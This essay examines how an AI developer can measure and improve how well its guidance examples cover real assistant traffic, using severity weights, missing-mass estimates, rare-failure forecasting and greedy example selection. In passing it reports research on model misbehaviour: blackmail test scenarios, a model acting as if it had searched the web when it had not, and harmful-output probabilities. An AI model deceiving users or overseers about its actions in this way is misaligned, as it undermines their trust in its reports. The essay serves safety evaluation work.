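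The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and without this step misbehaviour was 19%. If examples work mainly by teaching reasons, a developer gains little by matching its 40 examples to the usage distribution.

However, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on these conversations, while guidance examples also serve people and models who read a specification. The training set was small only by training standards. The 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas came from about 10,000 transcripts, so the training set's 3 million tokens would be about a thousand transcripts of the same length. The advice conversations didn't match the tests, but the researchers deliberately spread them across the constitution by dividing it into sections and writing scenarios for those sections, much as someone trying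 to raise clause coverage would.

They also blame poor coverage for much of the original problem. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so the model hadn't learned how to behave as an agent. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training, behaviour on the tests improved faster, even though the model never needed the tools. Comparing training data with traffic by chat and agent use would have shown this gap, which a comparison by topic could easily have missed.

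The tests also had clear right answers, since nobody writing the constitution thinks Claude should blackmail an engineer. Critics of the constitution worry more about situations where they can't tell what Anthropic wants. About 15 people working on AI safety discussed the document on the evening after its publication, and *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* lists their recommendations. One is to add more and clearer examples to the appendices. The participants wanted to know, for instance, what Claude may do if it has strong reason to believe that an armed group has stolen and is running it.

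A commenter defended the constitution's reliance on judgment, arguing that trying to cover every edge case is bound to fail. But the critics hadn't asked for complete coverage. One participant then replied that filling a couple of gaps where ambiguity serves no purpose would take little effort.

That may underestimate the harm an example could do. If models copy the answers of near-identical cases as readily as Yao and colleagues found, an example about stolen models could lead Claude to resist a legitimate customer with an unusual set-up. The critics would need to show that the example helps Claude respond to theft without making it suspicious of similar but innocent situations. Those who rely on judgment would need to show that Claude, and people reading its constitution, reach the same acceptable answer without the example.

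A developer could test both arguments on situations that its judges find unclear. Some judges would get only the specification, some would also get an example with just the answer, and others would get the same example with its reasons. Every judge would then decide three kinds of conversation: close matches (the changed password in the opening example), lookalikes that need a different answer (the forgotten password), and conversations on other topics that depend on the same consideration (the soup). If judges who see the diary example with reasons decide all three correctly, the developer can probably manage with a few well-explained examples. If they get only the changed password right, the developer will need separate examples for situations like the soup. If the diary example makes them refuse the forgotten password, the developer will also need an example that shows how that case differs.

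## Rare, severe and unseen situations

Suppose the invented developer deleted the ten crisis examples from its set of 40. Traffic coverage would fall only from 100% to 99%, because crisis conversations make up 1% of traffic and every other category still has an example. But people in danger might then get replies that nobody has thought through. Coverage can also look high because the sample missed a kind of situation, or because users can't bring it to the assistant yet.

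### Weighting by severity

To make coverage reflect harm as well as frequency, the developer can give each kind of situation k a weight wₖ:

C_w = Σₖ wₖ × pₖ × cₖ / Σₖ wₖ × pₖ

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary formula. If a crisis conversation counts 100 times as much as any other, the covered categories contribute 99 to the total and the crisis category contributes 100. Coverage is then 99/199, or about 50%.

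| Weight of a crisis conversation | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

Whoever sets the weight can therefore produce almost any figure below 99%. A product team that wants a good result has a reason to keep the weight low, and a safety team that wants more staff has a reason to raise it. People who work with patients or callers in crisis may know better than either team how much damage a bad reply does. The developer should at least fix the weights before calculating coverage. It should also publish each category's share and coverage so that readers can apply their own weights.

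People often don't need to agree on an exact weight. Suppose a second set of 40 examples covers crisis but not personal advice, which makes up 12% of traffic. With equal weights, the first set scores 99% and the second 88%. If a crisis conversation has weight w, then out of a total of 99 + w, the first set covers 99 and the second covers 87 + w. The second set is better whenever w is more than 12, so the choice depends on whether a bad reply to someone in crisis does more than 12 times as much damage as a bad reply to someone who wants advice. People who put the weight at 50 and people who put it at 1,000 would both prefer the second set, so it makes sense to report this crossover point along with the results for several weights.

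Large weights also magnify sampling error. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would usually contain between 80 and 120 about a crisis. If each of these has a weight of 100, the change from 80 to 120 alone lowers coverage from 55% to 45%.

#### Failure targets in software

Software engineers have long set stricter limits for failures that do more damage. Course slides from RIT reproduce a table by John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, of how often a program may fail. These are some of its rows:

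| Impact of one failure | Failures allowed per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 1 hour |
| $1,000 | 1 in a thousand | 6 weeks |
| One or two deaths, or about $1 million | 1 in a million | 114 years |
| Hundreds of deaths, or over $1 billion | 1 in a billion | 114,000 years |

In each row, the cost of a failure multiplied by its allowed rate comes to about $1 an hour. The weight of a failure is therefore its cost, and a failure that kills someone counts a million times as much as one that costs a dollar. By that standard, a weight of 100 for crisis conversations looks low. Using costs makes the weights easier to challenge, but somebody still has to put a dollar figure on harms such as an assistant revealing a user's pregnancy to her colleagues.

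Musa combined such targets with an operational profile, which *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". This is essentially the usage distribution. The RIT slides advise testers to concentrate on the most frequent and the most critical operations, and warn that the results depend on an accurate profile. A National Academies Press report on software testing adds that testers first have to describe the whole range of use, including infrequent cases. According to the report, field experience is the best test information.

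### Code coverage and faults

Testers also have decades of experience with code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during its tests. They can compare coverage with the number of faults the tests find, so they know something about whether high coverage is worth having.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined 31,000 sets of tests for five Java programs. Sets with higher coverage found more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults found was low to moderate. A 2021 post with the same title as the paper, on the software research blog It Will Never Work in Theory, concluded that the number of tests has most of the predictive value. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find neglected parts of a program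 but not as a target.

The same problem could easily arise with guidance examples. A set of 80 will usually cover more traffic than a set of 40, and it may also lead to better behaviour just because it contains more guidance. To find out whether coverage itself helps, a developer would have to compare sets of the same size.

Later results are mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes a study of 100 open-source Java projects that found no significant link between coverage and the number of bugs after release. It also describes a study in which tests found significantly more faults only once coverage was already high.

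*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) measured the mutation score of test suites, which is the share of small, planted faults that the tests catch. For tests written by language models, the correlation between mutation score and line coverage was only 0.11. Nearly all the suites ran close to 100% of the lines, so coverage couldn't distinguish good suites from bad ones. The developer's seven-category coverage has the same weakness, since any set of examples with one in each category scores 100%.

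Coverage tracks the detection of real bugs more closely in some comparisons. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found correlations below 0.5 between the two when it pooled all results, but moderate to strong correlations when it averaged the results for each model that wrote tests.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) is closer to the problem of guidance examples, because it measures how much of a written instruction the tests cover. With three tests, going from no to full coverage raised the chance of finding a fault by 15 to 39 percentage points on one benchmark and by 7 to 9 on another. As the number of tests grew, the benefit shrank substantially on the first benchmark and disappeared on the second. If this carries over to guidance examples, coverage matters most for very small sets and may matter little for a set of 40.

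A test can also run a line of code without checking whether the result is correct. Similarly, a guidance example can fall in the right category without settling how to handle the cases in it, and coverage figures based on categories won't reveal this defect.

### Kinds of situation missing from the sample

Severity weights can't account for a kind of situation that never appears in the sample, because its estimated share is zero and multiplying by a weight leaves it at zero. But the developer can estimate how much traffic belongs to kinds missing from the sample.

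Statisticians call this share the missing mass. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), work on estimating it goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good-Turing estimate is

M = N₁ / n

where N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample and n is the number of conversations. If 300 kinds appear once in 10,000 conversations, about 3% of future traffic will belong to kinds that the sample doesn't contain.

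To see why this works, we can hide each of the 10,000 conversations in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. It will be missing only if the hidden conversation was the only one of its kind, which happens 300 times in 10,000, or 3%. The next conversation comes from the same traffic, so it should be of an unseen kind about as often.

The estimate is particularly useful to a developer that writes examples from its own logs. If the developer writes one example for every kind in the sample, the examples will cover 100% of the sample but probably closer to 97% of next month's traffic. The developer can check this by matching the finished examples to a fresh random sample.

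#### How accurate the estimate is

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the distribution, so with 10,000 conversations a typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points.

That is good enough to distinguish 3% from 10%, but not 0.01% from 0.05%. At 10 million conversations a day, those two lower rates mean 1,000 and 5,000 conversations of unseen kinds. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no method can guarantee a small relative error without assumptions about the distribution. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) describes a favourable case where the shares of successively rarer kinds shrink regularly enough. Traffic to a general-purpose assistant may be like this, but a developer would have to check.

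The result also depends on how finely the developer sorts conversations into kinds. With eight broad categories, none will appear only once, so the estimate is zero. If the developer describes each conversation in full detail, every one is unique, and the estimate is 100%. It makes sense to treat two conversations as the same kind if the same guidance would settle both.

#### Counting kinds that appear once

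The developer can't get N₁ from a published usage report, because the minimum cluster size removes the kinds that N₁ counts. Removing the minimum isn't enough, because k-means usually puts a one-off request into a larger cluster nearby. If k-means does leave a conversation in its own cluster, this may only reflect the number of clusters the analyst chose.

A person or a language model could instead label the sample by comparing each conversation with the kinds found so far and adding a new kind whenever none fits. Missed matches make the estimate too high. For example, if the labeller wrongly gives each of 100 of the 10,000 conversations its own kind, N₁ rises from 300 to about 400 and the estimate from 3% to 4%.

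#### From the amount to the content

The estimate gives the amount of unseen traffic but not its content. The missing 3% could be questions about obscure hobbies or messages from people planning to hurt someone.

The best available guide to unseen kinds of conversation is the 300 conversations that are each the only one of their kind in the sample. If the developer wrote its examples without looking at this sample, and the examples settle 60 of the 300, then by the same hiding argument they will probably settle about a fifth of the unseen traffic. About 2.4% of future conversations would then be of a new kind and unsettled.

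A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new kinds a larger sample would reveal. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes it as an extrapolation from the discoveries so far. If the developer increases its sample by a fraction t, the expected number of new kinds is

U = tN₁ − t²N₂ + t³N₃ − …

where N₂ is the number of kinds that appear twice, N₃ the number that appear three times, and so on. Suppose these numbers are 300, 120, 60 and 35. Reading another 5,000 conversations, so that t = 0.5, should reveal about 150 − 30 + 7.5 − 2.2, or roughly 125 new kinds. Geneticists use the missing mass in a similar way to decide how many more genomes to sequence. The formula becomes unreliable when the extra sample is larger than the original, because the powers of t then grow instead of shrinking.

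### When nothing turns up

A developer may also want to know how common one particular situation is. Suppose it checks 10,000 conversations for users who want help secretly tracking a partner's phone, and finds none. If such requests make up a share p of traffic, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance is 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so that is the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence. At 10 million conversations a day, there could still be up to about 3,000 such requests daily.

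Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is always about 3/n. To bring the limit down to one request a day, the developer would have to search 30 million conversations, or three days of traffic, without finding such a request.

The rule assumes a random sample and a search that finds every case, but real searches miss some. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged only 60% of the conversations in one cluster of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content. If the developer's search also finds 60% of cases, the limit rises from 3 to 5 in 10,000, or 5,000 requests a day.

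OpenAI used a more demanding standard when it audited about 700,000 items of ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour after the release of GPT-5.4 (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). It assumed it would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and it allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, it could be confident of finding any kind with a rate above 0.00286%, which would appear about 20 times on average in the sample.

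They found no new type. But at 10 million responses a day, a type just below that rate would still occur almost 300 times daily. The limit also depends on their assumption that the audit detects every type that appears ten times. Their only evidence of the audit's sensitivity is one new type it found from an earlier model, and that type was fairly common.

### Forecasting rare failures

A failure can be rare because the situation seldom comes up, or because the model usually handles a common situation well but occasionally fails. In the second case, the developer can learn more by giving the model the same request many times.

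Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures that a test is too small to show. For each request, they estimate the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. The worst request in a large set usually has a higher p than the worst in a small one, and they found that it tends to rise in a regular way. The forecast has three steps:

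1. Take the ten highest probabilities in the test and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

The pattern might look like this:

| Number of requests | Failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
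| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

The number of zeros halves from row to row (8, 4, 2, 1), which puts the scores on a straight line. A developer that tried each of 1,000 requests once would probably see no failures. But if it measured the probabilities and extended the line, it would expect 100,000 requests to include one that fails a tenth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make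 a model look safer than it is.

These tests covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation, whereas large assistants receive billions of requests a day. More importantly, the method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, so it can show the effect of far more traffic of the same kind but not of new kinds of situations.

#### Small changes in wording

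Measuring a very small probability by repetition takes a very large number of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition for similar accuracy.

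Testing a model only once on each request can miss harmful behavior. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings. So a developer that tests one typical conversation per guidance example learns little about how the assistant will treat the other conversations that example covers. Outsiders usually can't measure these probabilities, because that requires access to the model's weights.

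*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains models so that forecasts of their worst behaviour become more accurate.

### Traffic that doesn't exist yet

All these estimates assume that future traffic will resemble past traffic. *Silent Success* (2026), a study of nine software checks that seemed to prove more than they did, raises the question of whether the population tested is the one the claim is about. That question applies here because a coverage figure from September's logs describes only September's traffic.

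The assumption may hold fairly well between one chat model and the next. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

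Most of the largest errors Williams and colleagues found came from differences between the test set-up and the live product. With those removed, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked seem to have mattered less. But these were successive versions of a similar product, and the data left out Enterprise accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. They warn against reading the results as evidence about models with substantially new abilities.

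#### Requests that users stop making

Coverage can rise because users learn what an assistant refuses to do and some stop asking. Suppose an assistant refuses every question about medication doses, and no guidance example covers these questions. They make up 4% of traffic at first, so coverage is 96% if everything else has an example. A year later, most users have stopped asking them, and their share has fallen to 0.4%. Coverage is now 99.6%, although the developer has added no examples and people still need to know their doses.

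The developer could look for this by comparing new accounts with old ones. If questions about doses make up 4% of conversations in a user's first week and 0.4% after six months, users may have stopped asking them because of the refusals. New users differ from experienced ones in other ways too, so the developer should also ask users what they have stopped using the assistant for.

Sometimes a developer wants this effect, as when people stop asking for help with stalking because the assistant always refuses. The examples about stalking might then look unnecessary because such requests are rare, but the requests could return if deleting the examples made the assistant refuse less consistently. Jones and colleagues mention the related problem that people who want to misuse a model may change their requests in response to how it behaves.

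#### New features

A new feature can bring in situations that had no traffic the day before. If the feature grows to 10% of conversations and no example covers them, coverage of 85% falls to 76.5%. A trial with a small group of users can give an early warning, but Jones and colleagues note that a trial doesn't account for changes over time. People may well use a feature differently once they are used to it.

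Before it launched computer use in October 2024, Anthropic tried to map the risks and tested the system by attacking it. The launch led to the Clio run described earlier, and safety staff used the clusters from that run to improve their safeguards, understand the harms better and act against accounts that broke the rules.

Tamkin and colleagues selected the conversations by feature rather than by suspected harm, so they didn't have to know in advance what they were looking for. A developer measuring coverage can do the same and report a separate figure for each new feature. This matters because a feature with 0.5% of traffic can change the overall figure by at most about half a percentage point, even if no example applies to it.

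This kind of monitoring works best for problems that many users share. It can miss a single severe case, and it can't prove that a behaviour is absent, because processing errors or deliberate evasion could hide it.

A new feature also has little traffic at first. Suppose 5,000 people let an agent make payments in its first week, and it never sends money to the wrong person. By the rule of three, the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as about one in 1,700 conversations. If the developer considers that too high, it has to decide how the agent should check payments without waiting for a logged conversation to show that an example is needed.

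## Choosing new examples from the gaps

A list of gaps isn't enough to decide which examples to write, because a gap such as "coding: 35% of traffic, two examples" might need twenty new examples or none. The hypothetical developer therefore reads a sample of conversations from each gap and discards those where the right response is obvious. It summarises each remaining conversation in a sentence and treats each summary as a candidate for a new example. If a feature has no traffic yet, staff have to invent the candidates.

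The developer might collect 80 candidates but have time to write only 20 examples, because several people have to agree on the right response to each. There are about 3.5 billion billion ways to choose 20 candidates out of 80, which is too many to compare.

### The greedy method

The developer can instead choose one candidate at a time. It works out how similar each conversation is to its nearest example and adds up these similarities. It then picks the candidate that would increase the sum most, adds it to the set and repeats. The method is called greedy because each step takes the largest immediate gain. The sum is

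F(S) = Σᵢ max_{j in S} sᵢⱼ

where S is the set of examples and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between conversation i and example j. Similarity here is one minus cosine distance, with negative values set to zero. Mathematicians call this sum facility location, after the problem of placing facilities such as warehouses close to customers. Divided by the number of conversations, it equals the mean-distance coverage described earlier, provided no nearest distance is above 1.

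Suppose the specification doesn't settle five conversations, and the developer has four candidates. The table shows the similarities.

| Conversation | Nearest existing example | House sale | Car sale | Failing tests | Full disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a flood from a house buyer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hide a crash from a car buyer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sell a fake handbag as genuine | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
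| Get a program to pass its tests | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Free up space on a full disk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The existing examples give a sum of 1.1. Each candidate would add the following amounts:

| Step | House sale | Car sale | Failing tests | Full disk | Choice | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Car sale | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | – | 1.1 | 1.0 | Failing tests | 3.7 |
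| 3 | 0.3 | – | – | 0.4 | Full disk | 4.1 |

In step 1, the car sale adds 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.5. The house sale comes second with 1.2, but in step 2 it would add only 0.3, because the car sale is already fairly close to the same three conversations. After three steps, mean-distance coverage rises from 22% to 82%.

If the developer had ranked the candidates once and taken the top two, it would have chosen the two sales and reached 2.9 instead of 3.7. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) shows that this mistake can hurt results in practice. Smola chose a few benchmarks whose scores should predict a model's scores on the rest. With 10 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, greedy facility location explained 94.5% of the variation in the other subjects' scores. Ranking the subjects once explained 88.6%, less than the 91.1% for random choice.

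The greedy method also takes little computation. Choosing 20 of 80 candidates takes at most 1,410 calculations of a candidate's gain. *A brief note on submodular optimization* (Alexanderian, 2025) describes a "lazy" version that needs fewer, because a candidate's gain can't grow as the set grows. In step 2 above, the failing tests still add 1.1, so the developer doesn't need to recalculate the gain for the full disk, which was only 1.0 in step 1.

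### What the guarantee covers

The greedy method always achieves at least about 63% of the best possible score for the same number of examples. To see why, suppose the best 20 candidates would together raise the score by 100 points. At least one of them must add 5 points or more by itself, so the first greedy choice adds at least 5 and leaves at most 95. By the same argument, each later choice gains at least a twentieth of the remaining points. After 20 choices, at most 100 × 0.95²⁰ = 36 points remain, so the greedy set has gained at least 64. As the number of examples grows, this minimum falls towards 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%.

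The method can miss the best set because it never removes an example it has already chosen. Suppose a broad candidate has a similarity of 0.6 with each of four conversations, while two narrow candidates each match a different pair perfectly and have no similarity with the other pair. The method picks the broad candidate first because it scores 2.4 and each narrow one scores 2.0. Adding a narrow candidate then brings the sum to 3.2, but the two narrow candidates together would have scored 4.0.

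The guarantee requires three things of the score:

- It is zero before the developer adds anything.
- Adding an example never lowers it.
- An example never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it.

A developer that already has 40 examples can meet the first condition by counting only the coverage that new examples add to those 40. The guarantee then applies to the added coverage. *Gap Detection* (2026) proves that the guarantee still holds when the sum is weighted, as long as no weight is negative, so the developer can use severity weights.

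The guarantee also assumes that every example takes the same amount of work to write. If some take more, such as an example about medication that needs a pharmacist, the developer can choose examples by gain per hour of work. It should then compare the resulting set with the best single example it has time to write, and keep whichever is better. According to Smola, the guarantee for this method is half as large, about 32%.

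None of this guarantees how the model will behave. Similarly, Dong (2026) writes in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that when choosing training data, the guarantee applies to the score, not to the trained model's accuracy. He adds that this kind of selection loses rare behaviour unless someone builds that behaviour into the data or the score.

Smola's results show how far a score can differ from the real outcome. On MMLU, the five subjects chosen by a closely related greedy method explained 92.0% of the variation, close to the estimated 92.1%. On a small collection of benchmark scores with two thirds of the entries missing, the estimate was 75.6%, but the method's predictions were slightly worse than guessing the average every time. No method did significantly better than random choice on that collection, because the data were too sparse to show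 which benchmarks resembled each other. Embeddings that don't accurately reflect which situations are alike could mislead a developer in the same way.

### When coverage becomes the target

Suppose a cluster of 400 conversations is titled "Help tenants write to their landlords", and no example is close to it. A language model that sees only the title might write an example about a tenant who wants the boiler repaired. A member of staff who reads the conversations might write one about a tenant who wants to hide a subtenant. If the boiler example raises the average similarity to the nearest example from 0.4 to 0.8, and the subtenant example raises it to 0.7, they add 160 and 120 to the sum, respectively. The greedy method therefore picks the boiler example, although it is already clear how to answer that request.

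The rise from 69.4% to 77.6% that Broestl and colleagues reported is weak evidence that the questions improved, because a language model wrote the new ones from the themes of poorly covered clusters. They warn that such questions may miss the hardest cases, which a human expert might think of.

Software testers have a similar problem. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that tests written by language models triggered between 25% and 78% of the faults in a program but detected at most 10% of them, because they ran the faulty code without checking that the result was correct.

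A better target can make added tests much more effective. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, a language model wrote extra tests for faulty programs. Tests aimed at running more of the code detected 18.2% of faults on one benchmark and 23.5% on another, while tests aimed at covering more of the written instructions detected 48.9% and 57.4%. A developer choosing new examples could similarly look for conversations whose answer is still in doubt, rather than relying on similarity alone.

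#### Conversations that cover themselves

The greedy method can also favour unusual conversations if the candidates come from the same sample that the developer uses for scoring, because each candidate then has a similarity of 1 with its own conversation. Suppose a very unusual conversation has a similarity of 0.2 with its nearest example. Choosing it adds 0.8 to the total, even if it helps no other conversation. A more typical conversation, already at 0.9, might add 0.1 for itself and 0.02 for each of 25 neighbours, or 0.6 in total.

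*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) describes this problem in training data selection, where the method tended to pick the noisiest items. Leaving out each candidate's effect on its own conversation fixes this, and here gives the unusual conversation 0 and the typical one 0.5. The 63% guarantee still holds. If a bad reply to an unusual conversation could do serious harm, the developer should deliberately give that conversation a larger weight.

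### Checking the new examples

The developer should measure coverage on later traffic that it didn't use to choose the examples. If it chose them from September's conversations, it can score them on October's. In a similar test, Smola chose benchmarks using older models' scores and predicted the scores of models released later. Facility location remained at or near the top, though he had only one such split for each collection of scores. If the developer rewrites its examples after seeing October's result, it needs November's traffic for the next score.

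Testing on later traffic reveals examples that fit only the peculiarities of one sample. It won't flag the boiler example, because tenants will also write about repairs in October. The developer should therefore keep a new example only if it changes a decision in the with-and-without test. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports that Meta uses a comparable filter for software tests written by a language model. The filter accepts a test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage, and most candidates fail at least one of these checks.

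The developer can build this test into the greedy method by setting sᵢⱼ to 1 if example j settles conversation i and to 0 if it doesn't. The sum then counts settled conversations, and the guarantee still applies. But an example can also make judges answer other conversations wrongly, as the locked diary did with the forgotten password. If the developer subtracts those conversations from the score, adding an example can lower it, and the 63% guarantee no longer holds. The subtraction is probably still worth losing the guarantee, because otherwise the score ignores the harm an example does.

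People should also review each example for realism and difficulty. To judge difficulty, reviewers can write down their own answer before they see the proposed one. If they all give the same answer with no trouble, the example may be too easy to be worth including.

Asking a language model to judge realism is risky. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model that scored the quality of user turns gave simulated users an average of 0.851 and a reference set of human dialogues 0.772. Part of the difference came from the simulated conversations being longer and the scoring rewarding follow-up questions. But the judge also seems to have given higher scores to the simulated users' cooperative, wordy style.

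### Synthetic and real conversations

Once the developer has chosen a situation, it could publish the real conversation as the example, but the user probably expected that conversation to stay private. Removing names may not be enough, since a colleague could recognise an unusual story. Developers therefore often write synthetic examples, with an invented user and details. This also lets them change one detail at a time and write about features that nobody has used yet.

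However, the invented user may behave quite differently from a real one. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured this difference for 24 language models playing users. They extracted users' goals from 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations in WildChat, then had each simulator pursue the same goals in conversation with an assistant.

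Another model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background information and responded to the assistant. Mehri and colleagues embedded the descriptions and grouped them into 500 clusters with k-means. They then used Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how the real and simulated users were distributed across the clusters. This is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance described earlier, and it is 0 when the distributions are identical. As a baseline, they compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

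| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Random mix of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, the furthest from real users | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users on coding, but its divergence was still almost nine times the baseline. On writing, a model trained to imitate users did better, at 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

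The remedy was to mix simulators that behave differently, choosing one at random for each conversation. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 removed about 9% of Gemini's excess over the baseline on coding and less than 2% on writing. Mixing two similar simulators didn't help, and one such pair did worse than its better simulator alone.

In coding conversations, Gemini rarely produced the terse messages and blunt orders that real users often write, and it was too friendly and grateful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found similar differences when it compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators were so cooperative that agents completed more tasks with them than with people.

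The difference between synthetic and real messages matters for guidance examples when the right response depends on how the user reveals the facts. A synthetic tenant might say in her first message that she is hiding a subtenant. A real one might write "letter to landlord, only me living here" and mention the subtenant two messages later, if at all. An example based on the synthetic tenant doesn't show what the assistant should do when it learns about the subtenant after writing the letter.

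A coverage score might not reveal this weakness, because an unrealistic example on the right topic could still score well. When Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw conversations instead of the descriptions of behaviour, every simulator looked close to real users because the wording and subjects overlapped.

The study covers only English conversations about coding and writing, and many guidance examples are brief exchanges that don't try to simulate a full conversation. But the study's simulators started from real users' goals, so the gap could be wider if staff invent the goals as well.

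As a reasonable compromise, authorised staff can start from a real conversation and keep its structure but change the details that could identify someone. The café owner could become a dentist writing about a former receptionist, as long as she still asks for the false statement only in her third message. Staff should then check that the changes haven't altered the right response.

### What to publish with a coverage figure

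Suppose the developer now has 60 examples and reports that they cover 21% of its traffic. Readers can interpret this figure only if they know how the developer calculated it. A useful report might contain the following:

| Item | What the developer might report |
|---|---|
| Traffic source and dates | 10,000 random chat conversations from October, with no business accounts or API traffic; examples chosen from September's conversations |
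| Share removed | 7% of these conversations, so coverage of the full sample is between 19.5% and 26.5% |
| Covering relation | A cosine distance of at most 0.3 between summaries, using a named embedding model |
| Granularity | 6% coverage at a cutoff of 0.2 and 48% at 0.4 |
| Weights | Every conversation counts once |
| Random baseline | 60 random conversations from September cover 25% on average, and between 22% and 28% in 50 draws |

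The baseline makes it harder to inflate the result by choosing a generous rule. If the developer raises the cutoff to 0.4, its examples' coverage rises to 48%, but the random conversations will also cover more. The examples look better only if they gain more coverage than the random conversations do.

The baseline takes more work under a stricter covering relation, which requires an example to settle the conversation. Random conversations from the logs don't come with approved responses, so staff would first have to write one for each of the 60.
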